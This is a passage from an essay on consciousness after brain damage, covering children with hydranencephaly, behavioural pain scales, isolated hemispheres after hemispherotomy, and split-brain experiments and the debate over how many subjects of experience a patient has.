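Merker predicted that a person's experience could not change from one content to another without the midbrain system. Susanne Watkins and Geraint Rees, in a commentary published with his article, pointed to a patient with a midbrain tumour who had lost the use of the colliculus on both sides. The patient was still aware of things and could detect single lights in an eye test. Merker conceded that this went against his prediction and suggested that the colliculus might matter only when several things compete for attention.

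### What 108 caregivers said

Barb Aleman, who founded the support group, ran an online survey of caregivers from March 2006 to May 2007. About 200 families used the group and a related website, and 108 caregivers took part. Most of the 408 questions were about practical matters such as medication and equipment, but 106 related in some way to whether the children were conscious. About 90 caregivers answered each of these.

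| Question about the child | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Feels pain? | 96% | 4% |
| Knows you and the immediate family? | 91% | 9% |
| Smiles? | 89% | 11% |
| Recognises certain voices? | 88% | 12% |
| Understands what people say? | 38% | 62% |
| Expects events, such as a regular television programme? | 37% | 63% |
| Uses switches purposefully? | 31% | 69% |
| Makes choices? | 27% | 73% |
| Has a yes/no response? | 15% | 85% |
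| Has ever turned to, touched or rubbed a part that hurt? | 9% | 91% |

When asked about the child's general mood, 58 of 98 caregivers chose "happy", 25 "quiet" and 13 "irritable". Aleman and Merker conclude that these children are conscious.

Parents who volunteer for such a survey may have unusually responsive children or be unusually keen to show that their children are aware. Aleman and Merker reply that the parents did not exaggerate when they had the chance. Most would presumably have liked to say that their child gave hugs, but 74% said no. Caregivers also reported that the children heard much better than they saw, as doctors would expect from the anatomy.

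This is a good reason to trust what the caregivers said about behaviour. It is a weaker reason to trust their answers about pain, because those required them to interpret the behaviour. Of the 85 written answers explaining how they knew the child felt pain, 70 mentioned crying or something similar. A caregiver can report crying accurately and still be wrong about its cause. Also, 29 of the children had died before the survey, so their caregivers were answering from memory.

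Aleman and Merker combine the answers into a description of a typical child. They say they include only characteristics on which at least 75% of caregivers agreed, but they do not always follow this rule. The description includes responding to one's own name, which only 66% reported. It also includes reactions to conspicuous objects, citing a question about "other reactions" to such objects to which 76% answered no. The answers do support what the description says about smiling, crying and recognising voices, but overall it makes the children seem a little more capable than the answers suggest.

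The 15% of children with a yes/no response, only about 13 in all, could be especially informative. A researcher could ask them questions with known answers, much as Monti's group did with a patient in a scanner, and then ask those who answered reliably whether something hurt. Their brain scans would matter as much as their answers, because the most capable children may also have the most working cortex.

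### Would they behave like this without feeling anything?

In *Consciousness in Children without Cerebral Cortex*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini published a letter from the grandmother of a girl with hydranencephaly who died at four. The grandmother wrote that the girl had learned to say two words and to colour, and asked how emotion could exist without consciousness. One reader replied that responding to the world and controlling one's movements might not require experience.

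Some of the behaviour certainly doesn't require a cortex. In 1926 the neurologist Eduard Gamper described a girl who smiled although she had no brain tissue above the thalamus, and even her thalamus did not function. Merker uses her case to show that spared cortex need not be responsible for a smile. But her smile can't settle whether experience requires cortex, since anyone who already believes it does will conclude that a baby can smile without feeling happy.

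Jaak Panksepp, another commentator, reported something similar in rats. He gave each of 16 students two rats, one of which had lost its cortex at three days old, and asked which was which. Twelve got it wrong, apparently because the rats without a cortex were livelier. Panksepp called this statistically significant, but if the students had been guessing, a result at least this lopsided in either direction would happen about 8% of the time. The more important finding is that the students could not pick out the intact rats by watching them for two hours.

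The children's behaviour is harder to dismiss as reflex when it depends on who is present. A simple startle happens whoever makes the noise, but 83% of caregivers said their child could tell family from strangers. Many described children who went still or looked away when a stranger spoke. This response requires memory and resembles that of an ordinary shy child. But a brain could also recognise a voice without conscious experience, and Watkins and Rees argue that many of the reported behaviours could be unconscious.

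Merker gives more weight to the children's absence seizures, in which a person stares blankly for a few seconds and stops responding. Sixty percent of caregivers reported something like this, and most of them found it easy to tell when the child was "back". Merker reasons that a child who can lose and regain consciousness must have been conscious to begin with. But caregivers can observe only that the child stops responding and starts again. Calling this a loss of consciousness assumes that the child was conscious before the seizure.

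The spared cortex could also be doing more than Merker thinks. He argues that if it explained the children's abilities, they should see better than they hear, since visual cortex often survives and auditory cortex hardly ever does. But they hear better than they see. This is a strong argument that they do not need auditory cortex to respond to sound. However, the same loss of blood supply often damages the optic nerve, which would cause poor vision even in a child whose visual cortex worked. The brainstem may also process sounds while some surviving cortex near the midline makes it possible to experience them.

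Daniel Collerton and Elaine Perry suggest a better test, which is to check whether children with less remaining cortex show fewer signs of consciousness. The caregiver survey could not do this because it did not include brain scans. If children with no working cortex proved as responsive as the others, Merker's critics could no longer attribute that responsiveness to spared cortex. They could still say, as Anton Coenen does, that the children were awake without experiencing anything. Coenen argues that the brainstem can keep a child awake, but that experience also requires the cortex and thalamus.

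A child who reliably recognises her mother does not meet the definition of the vegetative state. It is harder to tell whether she feels anything, and Merker admits that behaviour alone can never settle this. For him, the answer depends on whether she has a working mechanism of consciousness, and so on whether his theory of the midbrain is correct. I think it is more likely than not that many of these children feel something, mainly because their reactions are so varied and fit the situation so well. But I am much less sure of this than I am that S.A. and G.S. have experiences.

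### Piccinini's sleep test

In *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex*, Piccinini proposed that if the children have sleep phases like REM and non-REM, this would be evidence that they have experiences. Healthy people usually report dreams when woken from REM sleep. The mother of Nikki, an eight-year-old girl with hydranencephaly, told him that Nikki's eyes often moved rapidly while she slept.

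Her observation is not enough to identify REM sleep. About half of the caregivers in Aleman's survey said their child had jerky eye movements. A neurologist would also want to see relaxed muscles and a characteristic EEG. One reader pointed out that the EEG is likely to be very abnormal in a child without a cortex, so the child's sleep phase might be hard to identify.

We would expect a sleep laboratory to find something like REM sleep in these children whether or not they dream, because they have a brainstem, which plays the main part in switching REM sleep on. Vegetative patients also have some REM sleep. *Sleep in disorders of consciousness* found that they spent less time in it than minimally conscious patients did, which gives Piccinini's idea some support, but the difference was only just significant (p = 0.04). A normal cycle would show that the children's brainstems control sleep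 in the usual way, but not that the children dream.

A negative result would not prove much either, because people sometimes report experiences from non-REM sleep, and people who get little REM sleep still have experiences when they are awake.

### Judging pain in people who cannot report it

Doctors face a more urgent version of the problem with people who have a profound intellectual disability. Most of them have a cortex, and few people doubt that they feel pain. But those who don't speak can't say when it hurts or how much. K. J. S. Anand, a paediatrician who also commented on Merker's article, cites studies in which people with impaired cortical function received fewer painkillers than comparable patients without such impairments, even though they tend to have more pain. He recalls that surgeons used to operate on newborn babies without adequate anaesthesia because they thought babies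 were insensitive to pain.

A note attached to the official definition of pain said that people learn to use the word through injuries early in life. Anand objected that some readers had drawn a circular argument from this, in which babies must learn what pain is before they can feel it but must feel it to learn what it is. The current notes state that a person who cannot communicate may still be in pain.

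Nurses therefore assess pain by scoring behaviour. On the FLACC scale, an observer gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for the face, the legs, general activity, crying and how hard the child is to console, for a total between 0 and 10. Some children show pain in unusual ways, for example by going quiet, so a revised version lets parents add signs particular to their child.

To validate such a scale, researchers first check whether two observers who watch the same child give similar scores. Simple agreement can be misleading. If two nurses each record pain in 70% of videos, they will agree 58% of the time by chance alone (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The usual correction is

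kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

so nurses who agree on 80% of the videos have a kappa of (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. They have managed only about half of the possible improvement over chance.

Two nurses might agree because both are measuring fear, so researchers also check whether scores rise after something that hurts people who can talk, such as an operation, and fall after a painkiller. Ideally, the observers watch videos without knowing when the child had the drug. Even then, a strong painkiller can make a child drowsy, and a drowsy child moves and cries less whether or not the pain has gone. Researchers can also compare the scores with a parent's judgment, though parents rely on much the same signs as nurses. The best comparison is with children who have milder disabilities and can rate their own pain. If the scale tracks their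 ratings, researchers can extend it to children who cannot give any.

That last step assumes that the two groups show pain in the same way and that both feel it. This is a reasonable assumption for a child with a profound disability and a largely intact brain, but it is disputed for a child with hydranencephaly. Her score on a pain scale would probably rise during an injection and fall after a painkiller, but a critic of Merker could accept all these scores and still say that they measured the strength of her reflexes.

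Doctors are sometimes surprised when parents ask for an anaesthetic for a child with hydranencephaly. Hawkins's argument for giving unresponsive patients pain relief also applies to these children, although they are fragile and an anaesthetic carries medical risks for them.

### A living hemisphere with no way out

In other children, a large area of cortex is alive but cannot affect what they do. Surgeons perform a hemispherotomy when damage on one side of the brain causes severe epilepsy that drugs cannot control. They cut the fibres that connect the diseased hemisphere to the brainstem, the thalamus and the other hemisphere. They leave most of the diseased hemisphere inside the skull with its blood supply, because removing it causes more complications. The disconnected hemisphere cannot send signals to the muscles or receive them from the senses, except possibly for smell.

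The other hemisphere is still connected, and the patient wakes up and can talk about how they feel. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues, 2026) reports IQ scores from 47 to 102 in 22 such patients. The highest score was from a woman who had her right hemisphere disconnected when she was ten.

In 2020 Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini asked whether living cortex cut off from the body might be an "island of awareness", which has experiences although it receives no sensory input and cannot control movement. These experiences might resemble dreams, since a dreamer also takes in little from outside and hardly moves. If an isolated hemisphere were dreaming, the patient who talks to the doctor would not know.

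Functional MRI studies suggested that the isolated hemisphere keeps much of its normal organisation. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, studied two children and found activity there that a computer classified as similar to that of minimally conscious patients. Bauer and colleagues looked for the default mode network, a set of areas that are active together when people daydream or remember. They could analyse the isolated side in only 8 of their 26 patients, because the rest had too much damage in those areas. In those eight, the network's areas were still active together, but when their activity rose, activity elsewhere did not fall as much as it does in healthy people.

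Bauer and colleagues call this network necessary for consciousness, but say that finding it does not prove that the hemisphere is conscious. It is doubtful that the network is necessary, because psychedelic drugs can disrupt it while people have vivid experiences. It can also survive in deep sleep, under anaesthesia and in a coma, so its presence is very weak evidence of consciousness.

### Asleep in a waking brain

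In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (2025), Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, including Bayne, Seth and Massimini, used EEG instead. They compared recordings of ten children, taken while awake, before and after surgery. Surgeons had disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven children and most of the back part of a hemisphere in the other three. The second recording came between 7 months and almost 3 years after the operation.

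Slow brain waves carry more power than fast ones, and how steeply the power drops depends on how awake a person is. Roughly,

power = *A* × *f* ^ *β*

where *f* is the frequency, *A* is a constant and *β* is a negative number called the spectral exponent. If *β* is −2, waves at 10 cycles per second have a hundredth of the power of waves at 1 cycle per second. If *β* is −3, they have a thousandth. The exponent becomes more negative in deep sleep and under many anaesthetics. It does not do so in locked-in patients or in people who dream under ketamine, so it isn't just a measure of whether someone responds.

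After surgery, while the children lay watching cartoons, the exponent was more negative on the isolated side than on the connected side in all ten, and more negative than it had been before the operation. Colombo and colleagues compared these values with EEGs from 44 healthy children who had napped during the day. Activity on the connected side resembled wakefulness, while activity on the isolated side resembled the deeper stages of non-REM sleep. Nine of the ten values from the isolated side fell outside the range of the healthy children when they were awake.

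Colombo and colleagues conclude that awareness in the isolated cortex is probably absent or reduced. Their evidence is the best available, but it relies on a comparison with slow waves in people who can wake up and describe what they experienced. When researchers wake people from non-REM sleep, between 12% and 45% report a dream, depending on the study. Even in the deepest stage, about 30% of people in one large survey reported some kind of experience. Activity in the isolated cortex does resemble the kind of sleep from which people usually report nothing, with many slow waves, little fast activity, and no brief bursts called spindles. But the lack of spindles is less informative here than in a sleeper, because the thalamus produces them and surgeons have cut its connections to this cortex.

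The slow waves were also smaller and lasted longer than those of normal sleep, perhaps because the thalamus was no longer keeping them in time. Slow waves appear in normal sleep when the brainstem reduces its stimulation of the cortex, whereas surgery has ended that stimulation permanently in these children. The two causes might have the same effect on experience, but no one has been able to check, because researchers can't wake an isolated hemisphere and get a report of whether it had been dreaming. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, are clearly conscious despite strong slow waves, so slow waves can wrongly suggest unconsciousness in a brain that differs from those researchers used to calibrate the marker.

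Electrodes on the scalp might also miss a small area of more wakeful activity. Colombo and colleagues recommend recording from inside the skull when there is a medical reason to do so. Like Bauer and colleagues, they also suggest trying the PCI, which uses a magnetic pulse, because slow waves are less likely to distort its results. A low score would strengthen the case that the isolated cortex has no experiences. A high score would be startling, but researchers calibrated the PCI, too, on people who could report whether they had been conscious.

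For now, the result fits Merker's theory and most of its rivals. Merker thinks the midbrain produces a basic form of experience by itself, so he would not expect much from cortex that has lost contact with it. Coenen thinks the cortex needs the brainstem to keep it awake, and would expect the same. They disagree about the child with a brainstem and no cortex, and an EEG of isolated cortex cannot show which of them is right about her.

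## Split-brain patients: how many subjects of experience?

After a hemispherotomy, the disconnected hemisphere cannot control any muscles, so no one can test what it perceives. Split-brain surgery cuts only the main connection between the hemispheres. Both hemispheres stay awake and keep their links to the senses and limbs, and under the right conditions each acts as if it had perceived something different. Researchers therefore disagree about how many subjects of experience there are in a split-brain patient, a question that hardly arises with other patients.

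### The operation and the crossed wiring

The corpus callosum and the smaller bundles that join the hemispheres contain more than 200 million fibres, according to Myers (1984). Surgeons cut the callosum in people with severe epilepsy to stop seizures from spreading across it. Rosen (2018), in *One Brain. Two Minds?*, reports that the first patients had the operation in Rochester, New York, in 1939, and that extensive studies found hardly any change in them. Roger Sperry wondered what such a large structure was for. *A little history goes a long way*, a history of consciousness research, describes how he cut the callosum in cats and monkeys, which also seemed normal, and then designed tasks that sent information to one hemisphere at a time.

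In the 1960s Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph Bogen ran similar tests on human patients, relying on the way nerves cross between the two sides of the body. Each hemisphere receives visual input only from the opposite side of the point a person is looking at. Touch on the left hand goes mainly to the right hemisphere, which also controls that hand's fine movements. Either hemisphere can help move the upper arm. In most people, only the left hemisphere can produce speech.

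### A key and a ring

*Phenomenal Disunities in the Split Brain* (Lövgren, 2025) describes an experiment that Sperry reported in 1974. The patient looks at a fixed point between two screens, which hide her hands. For a tenth of a second, the word "key" appears on the left and "ring" on the right. She has no time to move her eyes, so her right hemisphere receives only "key" and her left hemisphere only "ring".

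When the experimenter asks what she saw, she says "ring" and denies seeing another word. He then asks her to use her left hand to find the matching object among several, including a key, a ring and a keyring. She picks the key but, when asked what she has chosen, says it is a ring. A person with an intact callosum would have read "keyring", but nothing the patient says or picks with her left hand indicates that the two words were combined.

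A patient known as Joe saw the word "Texas" on the left and drew a cowboy hat with his left hand, but could not say why. De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, also describe a guessing game. Experimenters flashed a digit on the left. Joe guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down to show whether to guess higher or lower, until he said the right number. It looks as if one hemisphere was answering the other's questions. But de Haan and colleagues note that a single person might have known the number, had trouble saying it, and helped himself by pointing. That is a fair account of the game, since people with aphasia often know things they cannot name. It fits the other experiment less well, because that patient confidently gave the wrong word instead of struggling to find one.

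### Explaining what the other hemisphere did

In the 1970s Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a teenager known as P.S. a snow scene on the left and a chicken's claw on the right. He then chose related pictures from a set he could see in full. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. When they asked him why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

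The speaking hemisphere had seen the claw but not the snow. It could now see the shovel, and the shed was a sensible way to connect the shovel to the claw. Gazzaniga called the process that produces such explanations "the interpreter". *The Lack of Self-Consciousness in Right Brain-Damaged Patients* reports his view that it belongs to the left hemisphere and depends on inferential reasoning as well as language. P.S. reasoned soundly enough, but he presented a guess about his own action as something he already knew.

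Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, saw something similar in TJ, a woman who had the operation at 49. They asked her to copy patterns with coloured blocks. With her right hand, she could not even arrange four blocks in a square, and she said something was wrong with her vision. Then she switched to her left hand and quickly made most of the patterns. This is an anecdote from a short session, but her explanation was plainly wrong, since she had used the same eyes with both hands.

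A fluent reason for an action is therefore poor evidence that the speaker experienced whatever prompted it. P.S. also treated the choice as his own and did not say that somebody else had moved his left hand. Anyone who claims that there were two subjects of experience in his head has to explain why he did so.

### What each hemisphere can do alone

Myers warned that intelligence tests usually require language and so underrate a hemisphere that cannot speak. In tests that avoid speech, the right hemisphere can match a picture that the patient cannot name to a written or spoken word, connect it with a related item, and remember it for a later comparison (summarised in Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018, *Unifying control over the body*). Each hemisphere can recognise the patient's own face.

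Right-hemisphere comprehension varies widely between patients. TJ made only 4 of 12 gestures with her left hand when Bekir and colleagues asked for them in words, but 9 of 9 when she copied the examiner. Her right hemisphere could evidently see the gestures and control the hand, so it probably had trouble understanding the words. NR, an 18-year-old man who had the same operation, had almost no difficulty. De Haan and colleagues add that right-hemisphere language tends to improve over the years.

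How well each hemisphere reasons depends on the type of problem. TJ's right hemisphere solved block puzzles that her left could not, and such puzzles are a standard part of intelligence tests. But in the 1980s Gazzaniga's group found right hemispheres that understood single words and still failed at a simple causal inference. After reading "pin" and "finger", they could not pick out "bleed". A right hemisphere like that may have experiences but very little ability to reason about causes, while the left hemisphere reasons about causes all the time, sometimes too readily.

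The right hemisphere could instead be acting without experience, as Bogen acknowledged. But Lövgren explains why its behaviour goes well beyond the prompted guesses of people with blindsight. To find the key, the patient's right hemisphere had to read a word, know what that kind of object feels like and search for it among others. If a whole person did this, nobody would doubt that she had seen the word. The patient denies aloud having seen it, but the hemisphere that speaks never received the word.

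The two hemispheres can also work at the same time. Volz and colleagues describe an experiment in which patients remembered two sequences of patterns, one on each side, while healthy people could not remember both. In another, patients searching for a target among other items found it about twice as fast when the items were split evenly between the two sides, while healthy people got no such benefit. These are among the few tasks on which brain surgery improves performance. The results are good evidence for two independent processors but weaker evidence for two subjects of experience, because a healthy brain also runs many unconscious processes in parallel.

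### Pinto's two patients

If each hemisphere is a separate subject with its own hand, a patient should respond best with the left hand to things on the left, and with the right hand or speech to things on the right. Textbooks presented this pattern as established, although the evidence was mostly clinical observation. Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain*, tested for it with many trials on two patients. Scans had confirmed that both patients' callosums were completely cut, and their operations had taken place at least ten years earlier.

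In the first experiment, the patients reported whether something had appeared and where, using the left hand, the right hand or speech. An eye tracker checked that they were looking at the centre when it appeared. They detected it almost perfectly and located it well above chance anywhere in the visual field, and it made no difference how they answered.

One of the two, known as DDC, then took further tests. He could compare two stimuli on the same side but not one on the left with one on the right. He was better at naming pictures on the right and at matching pictures on the left. Again, the way he answered did not matter, and he matched pictures on the left better even when he responded with his right hand. He was more confident when he was correct, which Pinto and colleagues took as a sign that he was conscious of what he reported.

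Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation splits perception without creating two conscious perceivers. A press release from the University of Amsterdam, where Pinto works, called the findings "strong evidence". *The Split-Brain phenomenon revisited* (2017) develops the idea into a model in which one conscious agent experiences two parallel streams of information that do not combine. De Haan and colleagues compare this to watching a film whose sound is out of sync with the picture.

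Schechter and Bayne (2021), in *Consciousness after split-brain surgery*, present the argument as an inference from a unitary agent to a unified consciousness. The inference is not safe, because two subjects could also give matching answers if enough information passed between them. Much of the dispute has therefore been about how information passes between the hemispheres.

### Cues, crossed control and other routes

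Volz and Gazzaniga suggested that one hemisphere might pick up signals from what the other makes the body do, which they call cross-cueing. Pinto had not tracked the patients' eyes while they were answering. The right hemisphere could have moved the eyes towards where it saw a dot, and the left hemisphere could have felt them move.

Pinto's group replied that cross-cueing can carry only about one bit of information, enough to choose between two possibilities. The case of a patient called LB shows why this reply is weak. In 1971 Gazzaniga and Steven Hillyard flashed numbers from 2 to 9 on his left, and he named them correctly. Choosing among eight numbers takes log₂(8), or three bits. But LB took steadily longer for larger numbers, and he said he counted silently until one of them "stood out". A single signal is enough for this, because its timing shows which number is correct. A patient can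 therefore convey any amount of information with a one-bit cue if he has enough time and knows the possible answers.

LB's trick makes answers slower, so response times can help detect it. When DDC and the other patient responded by hand to the colour of a circle, they were not significantly slower if the circle was on the opposite side from the hand they used. Volz and colleagues answer that the hemisphere that saw the circle may have moved the hand on its own side of the body. But that would not explain correct spoken answers about things on the left. Response times from those experiments would have been the most useful measurement, but Pinto's group did not report them.

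When a hemisphere controls the hand on its own side, the two hemispheres can seem to be combining their thoughts. The patient JW saw "bow" with one hemisphere and "arrow" with the other, and his left hand drew a bow and arrow. With "hot" and "dog", it drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, but never a hot dog. Each hemisphere had probably controlled the hand in turn and drawn its own word.

Pinto and colleagues doubt that a hemisphere can guide the same-side hand precisely enough to point. They also see no reason why patients would have learned to cue themselves, since eye movements normally let both hemispheres see the whole scene. Volz and colleagues reply that a driver has to react to an obstacle on one side before there is time to look around. They add that after ten years or more, the cues might be too slight for the patient or an observer to notice.

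A third group, led by Michael Corballis, thought both sides were paying too much attention to cues. According to Rosen, they favour a route that runs from the superior colliculi in the midbrain, through the thalamus, to the parietal lobes. A small bridge joins the two colliculi, and surgeons leave it intact. This route could carry crude information about where something is, so it would explain patients' ability to locate a dot better than their ability to name a picture. Pinto and colleagues reported that identification, like location, was well above chance, though naming was much better for pictures on the right. Volz and colleagues therefore go too far in describing these results as success with location and failure with identity.

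### What both sides accept

The 2020 review by de Haan and colleagues is unusual because Pinto, Volz, Hillyard, Corballis, Schechter and Bayne all co-wrote it. They agree that patients can detect and locate things anywhere in the visual field, however they respond. When patients in the early experiments said they saw "nothing" on the left, they may sometimes have meant that they could not identify what was there. Only a few patients can say whether two shapes on opposite sides are the same, but nearly all can judge whether two tilted lines on opposite sides would meet, or whether two dots that flash one after the other seem to move.

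The papers also agree that perception is more divided than action. In a 1972 experiment, patients saw a face made from halves of two people's faces, and the half they relied on depended on the task. They mostly named the person on the right, but when they matched the face to a photograph, they picked the person on the left, whichever hand they used.

Outside the laboratory, patients behave normally and say they feel unchanged. The review calls this a reason to doubt that a silent second subject exists alongside the one who speaks, because it would surely have made itself known. But the two hemispheres share a body, a past and nearly everything they see, so a second subject would seldom want anything different from the first, and could not say so when it did.

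The paper concludes that the evidence is insufficient to settle the main question. Two of its authors had previously taken firmer positions, Pinto in 2017 and Volz in 2018, when he found the case for two streams of consciousness compelling.

Three years later, Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023) returned to DDC's inability to compare the two sides in *Visual integration across fixation*. He saw two shapes for 0.12 seconds and said whether they were the same. With one shape on each side, he performed at chance but was highly confident on 52% of trials, compared with 21% when both shapes were on one side and he could compare them. He said that comparing across the two sides was easier. His speaking hemisphere may have seen one shape clearly and filled in the rest, much as P.S.'s filled in the explanation about the chicken shed. High confidence does not prove that he consciously compared two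 shapes.

In a second experiment, a circle or square appeared on one side, followed after a pause by an X or a question mark on the same or the opposite side. DDC had to say "X" if he saw an X and name the earlier shape if he saw a question mark. When the two appeared on opposite sides, he was right 80.8% of the time overall and 68.7% of the time on trials with a question mark. Pinto and colleagues take this as evidence that conscious, deliberate processing remains unified while automatic processing is split.

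The evidence is weaker than it seems. Someone who knows that a question mark rules out "X" has a 50% chance of guessing the shape. There were at most 48 question-mark trials of each kind, so DDC's 68.7% is probably better than chance, but the 58.7% he scored with both stimuli on the same side could easily be chance. Each piece of information was also a choice between two possibilities, which is what Pinto's group had said cross-cueing could convey. They reply that DDC would have noticed himself using such a strategy. LB did notice, but Volz and colleagues think patients don't necessarily.

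### A centimetre of fibres

Bekir and colleagues tested four people in Germany who had recently had the operation as adults. In three, the surgeon cut the whole callosum. In the fourth, BT, the surgeon left about a centimetre of the splenium, the rear end of the callosum, which mainly connects visual areas. The researchers expected BT to transfer what he saw but not what he touched.

In the touch test, the examiner touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient indicated the same place on that hand or the matching place on the other. The patients also named objects they held and counted fingers the examiner held up to one side.

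| | BT (splenium left) | NR (complete cut) | TJ (complete cut) | LJ (complete cut) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months since surgery | 70 or more | 6 | 34 | 26 |
| Touch, answered with the same hand | 10/10 | 7/8 | 26/26 | 3/4 |
| Touch, answered with the other hand | 10/10 | 3/8 | 4/30 | 0/3 |
| Objects named, right hand | 5/5 | 5/5 | 6/6 | 4/5 |
| Objects named, left hand | 4/5 | 3/5 | 0/1 | 1/5 |
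| Fingers counted, right side | 4/4 | 4/5 | 3/3 | not tested |
| Fingers counted, left side | 4/4 | 2/5 | 0/3 | not tested |

TJ's results are the clearest. She located every touch when she answered with the hand that was touched, but did no better than guessing when she had to use the other hand. When the examiner put an object in her left hand, she insisted that she felt nothing there, although she had located touches with that hand.

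The other results are less certain. Bekir and colleagues counted naming as impaired if the score was not significantly above 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five objects. NR named three objects with his left hand (p = 0.058), so he counted as disconnected, while BT named four and counted as normal. If NR did not know in advance what the objects might be, he was very unlikely to name three correctly by guessing. BT's perfect score on touch is also compatible with a mild loss, because someone who was right 74% of the time would get ten out of ten about once in twenty attempts.

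Brain scans support the contrast. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (Santander, Bekir and colleagues, 2025) measured which brain areas were active together while patients rested. Coordination between the hemispheres was greatly disrupted after a complete cut but largely preserved in patients with some fibres left, even with only a centimetre. However, the hemispheres' activity can be coordinated without communication between them. *Exogenously-driven interhemispheric functional synchrony in the split-brain* (2026), from the same group, reports that watching a film increased this coordination in eight patients, six of them with complete cuts, because both hemispheres were following the same film.

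BT's case limits what older studies can prove. Before brain scans, researchers often had to rely on the surgeon's report of what was cut. In 1988, Gazzaniga wrote only that surgeons were "presumed" to have cut both the callosum and a smaller bundle in the Californian patients. If a centimetre of remaining fibres can preserve normal performance, an unscanned patient who seemed unified may have had some fibres left. Unscanned patients who showed a disconnection are still good evidence, because leftover fibres would have hidden it.

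DDC's scans showed a complete cut, so leftover fibres do not explain why he seems unified. He also lost most of the anterior commissure, a smaller connection that all four German patients kept. He therefore has fewer fibres between his hemispheres than TJ but seems more unified. Michael Miller reported at a March 2026 meeting of the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that some of the German patients had done a version of Pinto's task with eye tracking and showed no sign of unified control.

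Time since surgery may explain the difference. DDC had lived with a divided brain for at least a decade, while the German patients with complete cuts had done so for less than three years. BT was also tested much later than they were, which complicates that comparison. If TJ and the others learn to answer with either hand over the next ten years, Volz and Pinto could both have been right about the behaviour of their own patients. We still would not know whether each patient had become a single subject again or had two subjects that had learned to cooperate.

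### One subject, two, or no definite number

The simplest explanation of the key and the ring is that there are two subjects. One experiences "key" and guides the left hand, and the other experiences "ring" and speaks. Critics object that there would then have been two subjects before the operation as well. That does not follow, because the operation could have divided one subject into two, as one flame can be divided into two.

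Integrated information theory predicts two subjects after a complete cut. It also predicts that at some point during the cutting, losing a few more fibres turns one mind into two. At the 2026 meeting, Christof Koch said that the German results support this. The results are consistent with it, but they compare a centimetre of remaining fibres with none, so they cannot show whether the change is sudden. Workspace theory would also lead us to expect one subject in BT and two in TJ, so the results don't favour either theory over the other.

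Pinto instead proposes that the patient is one subject with split perception. In 2003, the philosophers Tim Bayne and David Chalmers defended a related possibility, that a patient's experience is unified even though her access to it is not. She would experience "key" and "ring" together but be unable to use them together. Something somewhat similar happens when healthy people track several moving objects. Each hemisphere independently follows the objects on the opposite side, yet people seem to see all of them at once.

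Lövgren argues against this that the patient experiences both words but cannot use them together, and that the best explanation is that she does not experience them together. This last step is an inference to the best explanation, not a proof, since Block's example of the unnoticed drill suggests that a person can experience something without having access to it. But the comparison with healthy people is not close, because someone who tracks moving objects can say that there are objects on both sides, while the patient in Sperry's experiment denied that there was a second word. It is hard to understand what it would be like to see two words side by side while sincerely denying that one of them was there. Lövgren's conclusion is also compatible with there being two subjects, each with its own unified experience.

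Bayne later proposed that there is one subject whose consciousness switches between the hemispheres. On this view, the patient experiences "ring" when she speaks and "key" when her left hand searches, but never both at once. Bayne therefore rejects Lövgren's first step. The proposal fits the results with faces made of two halves, where patients responded to one half or the other depending on the task. It fits less well with the experiments in which both hemispheres remembered or searched at the same time. Bayne has to say that one hemisphere was then working without experience, though it was doing the same job as the other.

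Elizabeth Schechter argues that a split-brain patient has two minds but is one person. Each hemisphere thinks and experiences for itself, but neither thinks of itself as someone distinct from the other. This explains why P.S. described picking the shovel as his own choice. Schechter therefore agrees with the first view about how many subjects of experience there are, but disagrees about how many people there are.

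In 1971 Thomas Nagel suggested that there may be no definite number of subjects. He thought the patients cast doubt on the idea of "a single subject of experience and action". De Haan and colleagues illustrate this with one and a half points of view, though Nagel doubted that the subjects could be counted at all. A related idea is that two subjects share some experiences and not others. For example, both hemispheres might share a vague sense of something on the left, while only one experiences the word. This fits the mixed results better than any whole number does, but nobody has explained how one experience could belong to two subjects.

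Downey (2017), in *Split-brain syndrome and extended perceptual consciousness*, attributes the division to the experiments. On his view, conscious perception can depend on bodily actions as well as on the brain. Cues and eye movements would then be part of what unifies a patient's experience in everyday life, and preventing them in an experiment would create the split that the experimenter observes.

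### Asking each hemisphere to choose

Each of these views can explain why patients can answer with either hand, so that finding cannot decide between them. De Haan and colleagues propose letting the hemispheres make free choices instead. Each of four options would be paired with an activity, and the patient would choose an option by imagining its activity, as unresponsive patients imagine tennis. Researchers would use a scanner to read the choice from each hemisphere separately. There would be no correct answer for one hemisphere to pass to the other, and no visible movement to serve as a cue.

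| View | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Two subjects, whether or not they are one person | Each hemisphere makes a choice, and they agree only as often as chance allows |
| One subject with split perception | Both hemispheres show the same choice |
| One subject who switches | Only one hemisphere at a time shows a deliberate choice |
| No definite number | Any of these, or a mixture |

If both hemispheres picked at random among four options, they would agree on about 5 trials out of 20, and on 10 or more only about 1.4% of the time. But they share a lifetime of habits. If *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* are the shares of trials on which the left and right hemispheres choose option *i*, then

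chance agreement = *p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂ + *p*₃*q*₃ + *p*₄*q*₄

Suppose that both hemispheres like tennis and choose it 70% of the time, and choose each of the other three options 10% of the time. They would agree on 52% of trials without any communication, so researchers would have to compare the actual agreement with 52%, not 25%.

The right hemisphere must also understand the instructions. If TJ's right hemisphere produced no imagery, that would seem to confirm the switching view, even though it might only have failed to understand the words. Imagery tests miss most of the brain-injured patients who can visibly follow commands, so failing to detect imagery would prove little. Frequent agreement between the hemispheres could also mean that one hemisphere's decision had reached the other through the midbrain.

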